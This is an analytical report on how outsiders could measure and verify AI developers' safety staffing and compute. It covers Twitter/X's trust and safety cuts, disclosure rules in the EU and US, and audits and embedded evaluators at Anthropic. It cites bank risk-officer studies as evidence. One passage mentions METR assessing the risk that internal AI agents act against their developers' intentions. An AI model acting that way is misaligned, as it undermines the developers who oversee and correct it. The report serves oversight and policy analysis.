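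The early estimates of Twitter's job cuts came from a few people. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety, tweeted on 4 November 2022 that layoffs had affected about 15% of the trust and safety organisation, compared with about 50% of the company, as Shibu reported for Reuters. Eight days later Twitter dismissed many of its contract workers. Platformer journalist Casey Newton, citing company sources, reported that about 4,400 of 5,500 had been cut, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Fires Majority Of Twitter's External Contractors*. Sarah Roberts, an academic who studies content moderation, estimated that more than 3,000 had been.

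| Staff | Estimate or statement in 2022 | Reduction X reported to eSafety |
|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 15% (Roth, first layoffs only) | 30%, or 1,213 people |
| Trust and safety staff in Asia-Pacific | none in these reports | 45% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | none in these reports | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | "least impact" (Roth, on all front-line moderators) | 52% |
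| Contract workers of all kinds | 4,400 of 5,500 (Newton) or more than 3,000 (Roberts) | no comparable figure |
| Public policy staff | none in these reports | 78% |

The figure of 1,213 comes from an AFP story in The Malaysian Insight, and the percentages come from eSafety's release. Together they give the approximate size of the trust and safety staff before the cuts:

1,213 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 4,040 people

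Newton's 4,400 is therefore larger than the entire trust and safety staff, contractors included. Unless X hired many replacements, at most 1,213 of the dismissed contractors can have worked in trust and safety, so most must have had other jobs. Newton's tweet was about contractors in general, and he expected the cuts to affect both moderation and the systems that kept the site running. But Fortune (2022) used the number in a passage about cuts to moderation, where a reader could easily take it for a count of moderators. Roberts had explained a few days earlier, in a story that Fortune also carried, that almost all moderators were contractors but some contractors did other work.

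X's answers don't show whether 4,400 was right for contractors as a whole. Other reporters confirmed the cuts but not the number. Axios' *Elon Musk culls Twitter contractors after mass employee layoffs* (2022) cited sources who said Twitter had cut contractors in content moderation and other fields, but called the number unspecified.

Roth's 15%, which looks like half the true figure, described only the first round of layoffs. The contractor cuts and several resignations followed, and Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, reported at least a dozen more cuts in January. It is unclear whether Roth's total included contractors. If it did, 15% was about 600 people, and the other 600 or so left later.

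An overall figure can also hide the most serious cuts. Moderators made up much of the trust and safety staff, so the overall figure is a poor guide to cuts among the engineers who build tools for detecting abuse. X lost 80% of those engineers, which a reader would not have expected from any of the press estimates above.

Twitter's executives described the cuts accurately but flatteringly. The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* reported that Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed the January cuts but said Twitter still had thousands of people working on moderation and had not cut the teams that did it daily. Her statement fits X's later answers, which imply that about 2,800 trust and safety staff remained, but she chose the most reassuring group to mention. Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022) reported that Roth had tweeted while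 at the company that safety had improved by some measures, but by the end of November, after leaving, he was warning that too few staff remained for safety work.

Some press accounts erred in the other direction. WIRED's *Twitter's Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022) reported that Musk had laid off 7,500 full-time employees and that, according to researchers and activists, the team handling toxic content had "vanished". Twitter had about 7,500 employees in total and laid off roughly half of them. The researchers were probably right that nobody answered their reports any more, but losing their contacts did not mean the company had lost all its moderators.

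Official figures have faults as well. X left parts of eSafety's questions unanswered even after two extensions, and eSafety found several of its answers incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. X corrected some of them after the deadline. X supplied the numbers itself, though under a legal duty. eSafety's release describes the fall in trust and safety staff as "a third" in one place and 30% in another, a difference of about 130 people. News outlets then introduced further errors. India TV (2024) gave the cut in public policy staff as 68% instead of 78%, and AFP wrote that 1,213 people "had left", although a net reduction of 1,213 could mean that more left and X replaced some of them.

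### Which errors a second source can fix

The mistakes in these cases fall into five types, and a second source helps much more with some than with others.

| Type of error | Example | Can a second source fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: the label covers different jobs for different people | "Safety team" at xAI leaves out product safety leaders | Yes, if the reporter asks whom the label includes |
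| Coverage: the count includes too many people or too few | Twitter's contractors stand in for its moderators | Yes, if the source has seen the breakdown |
| Timing: the number is right for another date | Roth's 15% came before the later cuts | Yes, usually by giving a date |
| Selection: the people who talk are not typical | Former staff talk more freely than current staff | Rarely, since the next source tends to resemble the first |
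| Deliberate framing: the speaker picks a true but favourable figure | Irwin points to the daily moderation teams | Partly, because a critic may pick an unfavourable one |

Agreement between sources can hide an error. Suppose a company has nine safety staff in three teams of three that rarely meet. Two former members of the same team honestly tell a reporter that "the safety team" had three people, so the reporter prints three instead of nine. A third former member of that team would only make the wrong number look more certain. To find the error, the reporter needs a source from another team or an organisation chart.

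Reporting is most reliable about events. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team (relayed the same day by Goldman, 2024). OpenAI told about 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them, so many people could have contradicted the story if it had been false. A company may still dispute how an event is described, as OpenAI did when it denied having disbanded its Preparedness team.

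Rough figures can also be accurate enough to use. If xAI's team had five people instead of two or three, it would still have been far smaller than the teams of dozens that Siddiqui and colleagues report at rivals. Even if Superalignment received twice as much compute as Kahn's sources believed, it would still have received far less than was pledged.

Precise shares are the least reliable claims because the source has to know both the safety headcount and the company total, for the same date and under the same definition, and few employees do. If a source estimates that 60 of a company's 2,000 employees (3%) work on safety, and each number could be off by 20%, the true share could be anywhere from 2% (48 of 2,400) to 4.5% (72 of 1,600). Unless the reporter has seen personnel records, "3%" is best read as "a few per cent", and a later report of 4% would not be evidence that the company had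 hired anyone.

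## What companies must disclose, and who could check it

A developer could settle most arguments about the size of its safety team by publishing figures from its own records. None of the main frontier AI laws in the EU or the United States appears to require this. A law can require a company to have safety resources, to report them to a regulator or to publish them. These duties are separate, so a company might have to employ enough safety staff without having to tell anyone how many it has.

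| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must safety resources exist? | Must a regulator get figures? | Must the public get figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law now in force | Yes, at an "appropriate" level | Not routinely | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only by implication | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Only by implication | No | No |
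| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026, and law unless the governor vetoed it | Only by implication | No, but auditors must examine the company | No |

### The EU's duty to allocate resources

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to regulating safety capacity. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models on the EU market. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text). These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and include human, financial and computational resources, as well as access to information.

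Those are headcount, budget and compute. Measure 8.1 deals with authority, so the two measures together cover every indicator of safety capacity except attrition. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to have an executive monitor risk management, but this person "must not also be responsible" for core business such as research and product development. OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice-president of research and safety, so the company would probably have to name somebody else for this role.

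The weak point is the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. The definition gives no minimum, so a company with 20 safety researchers and another with 200 could both argue that they comply.

The Code's reporting rules do little to expose the difference. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them, but the report covers the model's risks and safeguards. They must also describe who is responsible for what. Under Measure 10.1, they keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to halve a safety team might count, but the AI Office would have to know enough to ask about it, and confidentiality rules would cover the answer.

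A large cut could also oblige a company to update its report on a model. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The examples include new capabilities and serious incidents but not the loss of the people who monitor the model, though a regulator could reasonably say that losing them undermines the argument just as much.

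The publication requirements are weaker still. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore comply without publishing any figures about its staff.

The Code is also optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies may comply with the AI Act in other ways, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission gains the power to demand information and access to models.

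Using that power also takes staff. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, as part of a team of 200 for the whole Act. They also wanted faster hiring and better pay, since the unit competes for researchers with the companies it supervises.

### California, New York and Illinois

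California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the summary at the head of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. Implementing a framework takes staff, so the law implies some minimum of resources, but it doesn't require developers to disclose how many people do the work or what it costs.

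*California SB 53* (2025) comes closest to setting a standard for resources in its opening findings, where the California Legislature wrote that collective safety depends in part on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That finding gives a reason for passing the law and does not require developers to spend a particular amount.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that 200 people worked on such risks when the true number was 60, California's attorney general might have grounds to sue. The rule makes voluntary figures more believable, but it may discourage companies from publishing them, because a company that gives no figure can't be penalized for a false one. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.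 Those summaries could easily include the number of people who oversee the models, but the law doesn't require it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section called "Large frontier developer disclosure", which covers who owns the company, not its safety capacity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a duty to keep current filings on ownership and business information with a state agency, and notes that Illinois has a similar requirement.

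RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new state office will have power to make rules under it, so New York could conceivably ask for more detail without a new law. The office will also have its own income from assessments on large developers, which will fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York could use this money to pay people to check companies' figures, if it ever requires any.

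Illinois's SB 315 would make third-party audits mandatory, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. RAISE and California's SB 53 leave such checks to the company, though SB 53 requires it to disclose whether it used them. In June, the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The state constitution gives the governor 60 days after receiving a bill to veto it, and that deadline passed no later than September.

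An audit could make a vague promise about resources checkable. In its framework, for example, Meta promises its risk director sufficient people, money and compute. An outside auditor could ask for the director's budget requests and count how many Meta refused. But the auditor would be judging Meta against a promise Meta wrote for itself, and a company that made no such promise in its framework could not be found to have broken it.

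In July 2025, California lawmakers amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement, according to CSIS. SB 813, introduced by state Senator Jerry McNerney the same year, instead proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify that developers had acceptably reduced their models' risks. As introduced, the bill did not require developers to report staffing or compute figures.

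### The federal drafts of 2026

The most detailed audit proposal is federal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Future of Privacy Forum lists what the auditors would get and do:

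- They would see unredacted materials, though developers could set reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets.
- Their reports would describe the materials reviewed, the methods, and any limits on the assessment.
- They would assess internal controls and report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness".
- A federal agency could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

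The draft borrows much of this language from financial auditing, where a material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls serious enough that a major error could go undetected. A monitoring team too small to read the alerts it receives would seem to qualify. An auditor could therefore report on safety capacity under this draft, but the listed contents don't require auditors to count staff in the same way.

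The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which would affect SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 most. Developers might therefore have a federal auditor but no longer have to follow the state rules. Semafor reported that the sponsors wanted comments before introducing the bill. If this Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill will have to start again in the next Congress.

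According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a bipartisan group introduced another federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, in March 2026. It would require companies to publish information on the computing power used to train and run their models. Those figures would supply part of the total needed to calculate safety research's share of compute, but not the amount safety research used. If a developer reported 60 units for training and running its models, a reader would still not know whether safety research had used 1 unit or 10.

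The industry's own proposals have the same gap. Anthropic's legislative framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), recommended that developers publish test results, a safety framework, a document about each new model and a risk report at least every six months. All of these describe models and how a company manages their risks. Still, the risk report would be a good place for a page of staffing and compute figures, since the company would have to update it regularly anyway.

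### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish far more about themselves, and they can be sued for material misstatements. Two of the disclosure rules concern staff and research.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a listed company to describe its workforce, including "the number of persons employed by the registrant", where this is material to understanding the business. The company must also describe any workforce measures that its managers focus on in running the business. A developer whose board tracked the size of the safety team against a target might therefore have to disclose that measure, but a developer that never set a target would not.

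American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense each year, but that total reveals little about safety. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 lists 183,323 employees and $49.3 billion in research and development expense, which covers work on everything from search to self-driving cars. If Google DeepMind had spent $500 million on safety that year, it would have been about 1% of the total, and readers could not have identified it from the report.

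A new accounting rule will help slightly. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed companies have to split their main expense lines into components such as employee pay and depreciation. Analysts can then see roughly how much of a research budget goes to people and how much to the company's own equipment. This would improve the total used in a safety ratio, but it would not show how much of that total goes to safety.

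These rules would not require Anthropic to add a safety budget to the share-offering document it filed in October, or OpenAI to include one if it lists. xAI is even harder to track because SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and an employee total for SpaceX combines AI researchers with rocket engineers. The risk section is probably the best place to look in share-offering documents, since lawyers tend to make it broad. A warning that a company may fail to keep its safety researchers would show that it considers them important to investors, but not how many it has.

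A company could voluntarily disclose how many people it has working on safety, and investors might press it to. Meta's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that around 40,000 people there worked on safety and security, and that the company had invested more than $20 billion in this since 2016. Most of that work concerned abuse on social networks, and he did not define "safety and security" in his testimony. Still, if Meta can count a workforce that large, it can presumably count a group of a few hundred.

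### How platforms report their moderators

Social media companies already have to disclose staff numbers of this kind in Europe. Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish figures twice a year on their content moderation staff, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States". They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Every year an independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks whether it has met its duties under the Act.

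The first reports came out in autumn 2023. YouTube reported 16,974 moderators, Google Play 7,319, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. News stories compared these figures as if they measured the same thing.

X's and TikTok's figures counted different things. X's figure of 2,294 covered only moderators working in English, who also handled posts from outside Europe. TikTok's figure covered people dedicated to moderating content in the EU. Platforms can also count a moderator who works in both German and Dutch either once in total or once under each language. Under the second method, if 100 people each handle two languages, the language rows add up to 200. Article 42 itself doesn't specify whether platforms should report headcount or full-time equivalents.

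Other numbers in the reports were more useful because the differences were too large for definitions to explain. X listed 81 moderators for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and one each for Dutch and Polish. One person can't cover Poland, a country of 37 million people, around the clock, regardless of how X counted its English speakers. The English figure was roughly in line with X's answers to the Australian regulator, which implied about 2,800 trust and safety staff of all kinds.

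The reports became more useful once there were two to compare. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded information from X after comparing its latest report with the one from October 2023. The comparison showed that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and reduced the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to 7. Outsiders had relied on leaks to track X's earlier cuts, but this time X had to publish the evidence itself, and a regulator with legal powers acted on it.

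Companies can report inconsistent data even when they use a standard form. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied another part of the Act, a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision. They analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure, and many records were inconsistent, most of all X's. These records covered moderation decisions, not staff.

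The Commission has since imposed uniform templates for the reports too. Platforms had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025 and published the first reports using them in early 2026. AI regulators could save two years by starting with a template.

Auditors would also have a harder job with AI developers. Languages are established categories, and an auditor can test whether a moderator speaks Dutch. The line between safety research and product work is much less clear, so a rule for AI developers would need more careful definitions than Article 42 has.

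### What a usable disclosure would contain

A disclosure standard should let readers calculate several ratios from the same numbers, because no single definition of safety work suits every purpose. The table shows an invented six-month report from the larger firm in the earlier examples, which has 1,000 research staff. All staff figures are average full-time equivalents over the period.

| Research work | Employees | Contractors | Share of R&D compute |
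|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | 0 | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 30 | 10 | 1% |
| Safeguards research | 40 | 25 | 1.5% |
| Work that improves both safety and products | 45 | 5 | 4% |
| All research and development | 1,000 | 150 | 100% |

Readers can apply their own definition of safety work to the table, so the company can publish it without first settling the definition. Counting only the first three rows gives 130 employees, or 13% of the research staff, and 5.5% of compute. Including dual-purpose work raises these shares to 17.5% of staff and 9.5% of compute. If contractors are included, the first three rows account for 165 of 1,150 people, or 14.3%.

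Companies would report security, trust and safety, and policy in a separate table that uses company-wide totals. The compute that runs safety classifiers on customer traffic would also go in that table, since it isn't research.

The company should publish the average headcount of its safety group for each period as well as the headcount on the last day. Suppose a group has 100 people from January until the last week of June, when it hires 60 more. The headcount on 30 June is 160, but the average over the 26 weeks is about 102, which is a much better guide to how much work the group did. The company should also publish arrivals, departures and transfers so that outsiders can calculate attrition.

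Companies should count shared staff by the fraction of time they spend on safety. For most people, a manager's estimate to the nearest day a week would be enough. Contractors need their own column because companies can cut them faster than employees, and because a total for both can hide a deep cut to one group, as it did at X.

A company that changes its definition of safety staff should also publish a revised figure for the previous period. Suppose it reports 120 safety staff in one half-year and 180 in the next, which looks like 50% growth. If 50 of the added people are an existing reliability team that was relabelled, growth under the old definition is only from 120 to 130, or 8%. Publishing a revised figure prevents a company from inflating its growth by relabelling staff, but it can't prevent the company from choosing a generous definition in its first report.

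Companies should break down their spending by the same categories as staff, with pay and compute shown separately and compute valued at cost. The total should cover actual spending and exclude pledges and grants to outsiders.

Finally, somebody outside the company has to check the numbers. If a company claims 150 safety staff, an auditor could pick 60 of them at random and ask each one, and a colleague, what they worked on. If 6 of the 60 mostly did something else, the best estimate is that about 15 of the 150 don't belong in the count. Publishing this 10% error rate beside the total would be more informative than saying the figures are "fairly presented". An auditor could check compute the same way, by sampling computing jobs instead of people.

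### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has started an experiment that could provide such a check without a law. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. The company also wants them to monitor key metrics, including how it allocates compute.

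On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

METR's team of six researchers has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

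METR had less freedom in its eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which began in August, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did see staffing data and training compute figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. So an outside evaluator has already examined the kind of records a safety headcount would need, though for a different purpose.

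It isn't clear whether the new terms would let METR publish a safety compute share. Anthropic's October announcement gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public, but Сизов's examples of redactable material don't include it. Anthropic has already published one such share, 6% for a week in July, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that a later figure from METR must stay secret.

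Gyges thinks the arrangement is worthless as a check. He argues that METR is too small and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. It also isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

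The criticism of METR's authority is right, and it matters a great deal if the evaluator is supposed to stop a dangerous model. It matters less for verifying a headcount, which requires the records, permission to question staff and the freedom to publish a result Anthropic dislikes. Some evidence suggests METR would use that freedom. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. This is only modest reassurance, because an evaluator on friendly terms with a company can disagree about a threshold more comfortably than about a scandal.

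Money is a bigger problem with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, even though Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. The EU's Code defines an independent external party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluation team might not be.

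New York's assessments on developers could be a model for pooled funding. If every large developer paid into one fund and a public body chose the evaluators, no company could punish an unwelcome finding by hiring somebody else. Financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit, but the law requires listed companies to hire an auditor, and regulators can punish a firm that approves false accounts. Embedded evaluators have neither protection yet. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

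An evaluator inside one company can't compare it with others either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better precedent for that. It describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Adding a standard staffing table to the next such exercise would produce the first comparable figures for four leading developers, collected by the same people.

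### Trade secrets, cost and gaming

Companies would first object that the figures reveal their plans. This objection is partly valid for compute, because a rival that learned how much of a developer's research compute goes to training could estimate the size of its next model. Reporting percentages doesn't solve this, because anyone who knows the total can convert them back into amounts. For example, if a company is known to have 4,000 employees and reports that 3.75% work on safety, anyone can calculate that 150 do.

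A safety headcount gives competitors little to act on, and companies can reduce the remaining risk in several ways. They could publish ranges, release exact numbers a year later, or give exact numbers to a regulator and ranges to the public. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, to the extent they can. Under the same rule for headcounts, outsiders would see which companies considered the size of their safety team a secret.

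Cost is a weaker objection. If a manager needs 15 minutes to classify each of 1,000 research staff, two reports a year would take 500 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $100,000 a year. California's rules for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the count would cost a covered company at most 0.02% of its revenue. An independent audit would add to the cost, and classifying millions of computing jobs would cost more than classifying people. But the total would still be tiny compared with the billion dollars Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation. Smaller developers could report less, as the EU's Code already allows for some of its requirements.

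The most serious objection is that companies could game the headcount. Requiring them to revise figures for earlier periods deals with relabelled teams, and an auditor's interviews might catch researchers whose safety projects exist only on paper. Neither measure would expose a company that hired low-paid junior staff to raise the count, since those people would really be working on safety. Reporting pay alongside headcount would help, because a team that doubled in size while its payroll rose by a fifth would plainly have shifted towards lower-paid staff.

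Outside checks probably work best when they use several measures. A developer can inflate its safety headcount just by changing job titles. To inflate headcount, compute and payroll together, and keep the figures consistent with each other and with what staff tell an evaluator, it would have to spend much of what real safety work would cost.

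## Whether more safety capacity means safer systems

A company could publish a fully audited count of its safety staff and still release a dangerous model. The count is useful only if companies with more safety capacity tend to have safer systems, or if a fall in capacity gives warning of trouble. There are good reasons to expect both, but there is almost no direct evidence from AI companies, and the best evidence comes from banks.

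### Why staff and compute should matter

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in making safety work look worthwhile, but a company does need staff to test its safeguards. He also mentions developers' willingness to hold a model back, which does not come from having more staff and chips.

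Low safety capacity is generally better evidence of danger than high capacity is of safety. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting that meeting a particular security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which is 200 to 400 people at a company with 4,000 staff. If that company had only 40 people doing this work, an outsider could reasonably doubt that it met the standard. Having 400 would be much weaker evidence that it did, because they might be protecting the wrong things.

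A sharp fall in safety capacity can also be a warning before anything goes wrong. Suppose ten reviewers each read 50 flagged conversations a week, just enough to cover the 500 that are flagged. If the company cuts the team to four, 300 conversations go unread each week, and the backlog reaches 1,200 after four weeks. The risk rises as soon as the team is cut, even if the first serious incident comes much later or never.

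The same can happen without a cut if the amount of work grows. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the number of testers had stayed the same, they would have had about half as much time for each step in capability.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that companies disclose to investors their quarterly compute spending on each stage of training, on safety and on running models.

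### Objections and replies

Some executives think counting safety staff is a mistake because every employee is responsible for safety. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, Elon Musk answered criticism of xAI by writing that "everyone's job is safety". He said Tesla and SpaceX have no massive, independent safety department either. OpenAI made a more careful version of this argument when it moved its safety teams under research in 2026.

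The objection is right that counting named teams misses safety work spread across other staff. If 1,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 50 full-time staff. But a company that works this way can still estimate the hours. Safety work that is a small part of everyone's job is also easy to drop before a deadline, and some tasks, such as investigating alerts at night, need a named person. Tesla and SpaceX are imperfect comparisons because regulators can order a car recall or ground a rocket. A source told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone there was working on it.

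Another objection is that safety research can make models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses a mathematical model with two kinds of danger. One builds up each month that a powerful model is in use, and the other comes with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both by building knowledge. If it also speeds up capability research, the company reaches dangerous capability levels sooner and has less time to learn how to handle them. In this model, committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capability.

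Dean and Larsen propose a strict rule that counts dual-purpose research as capabilities work. That rule suits a cap on development, but listing dual-purpose work separately is better for measuring safety capacity. Jobs such as reviewing alerts or guarding model weights do little to make the next model more capable, so the objection that safety work advances capabilities has little force for them.

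AI agents make staff counts harder to interpret, because a headcount includes human researchers but not agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In the company's experiment on supervising stronger models, nine agents outperformed two human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

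Agents make headcount a worse measure of output, though it is still useful because people choose the problems and decide whether to trust the results. Suppose a company has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and agents triple the capabilities researchers' output but raise the safety researchers' output by only half. Safety's share of the staff stays at 10%, but its share of the output falls to about 5%. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as fast as capabilities research. To track the effect on oversight, they suggest starting with how researchers spend their time, what AI agents have permission to do, and where companies use AI in high-stakes decisions.

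The remaining objection is that a published target invites relabelling. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method of disclosing compute is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to misreport, so they propose much heavier auditing. A staffing figure with no penalty attached should create less pressure to misreport than a cap on a company's main business. Still, raters and investors would reward a high number, so some relabelling is likely from the first report onwards. Banks are a good test of what happens when companies create safety posts partly to satisfy outsiders.

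### Risk officers at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks with stronger risk management took fewer dangerous risks. Their study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (*Journal of Finance*, 2013), covers 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli read the banks' annual reports and other public filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts for each bank in each year, four about the chief risk officer and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

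| Fact recorded | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole company | 80.6% |
| That officer ranks as an executive | 40.2% |
| That officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the committee has experience in finance | 30.7% |
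| The committee met more often than the average bank's committee that year | 43.9% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts into one index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights by how the facts vary together, so the researchers didn't have to decide which matters most. Companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so when the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth.

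The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical method. That would modestly reduce a 4.7% loss, to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

The index also helped predict how banks fared in the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. This supports the idea that outsiders can learn something useful from public documents before a disaster. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft also linked high scores to smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities and less trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), but in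 the later version neither link was statistically significant once they controlled more flexibly for bank size.

The hardest problem was working out what caused what. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer might contribute nothing. A bank that has just lost money may also cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this in several ways:

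- They compared each year's risk with the previous year's index, so that the controls came first.
- They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture between banks.
- They included each bank's tail risk in the two previous years, in case past losses explained both its controls and its current risk.
- They predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, a change the bank itself had not chosen.

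The link held in all four tests. The last test is not conclusive, because regulators may put the same pressure on banks of similar size, and that pressure could reduce risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, which suggests that a low score on the index partly reflects a lasting attitude to risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk, although the combined index did. For anyone tracking AI developers, a single indicator of authority may therefore be much less informative than several together.

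### When the law required risk officers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law as a natural experiment on 94 banks between 2005 and 2015.

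The study compared banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that a committee or a risk officer reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk did fall across the banks after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the new officers reduced it.

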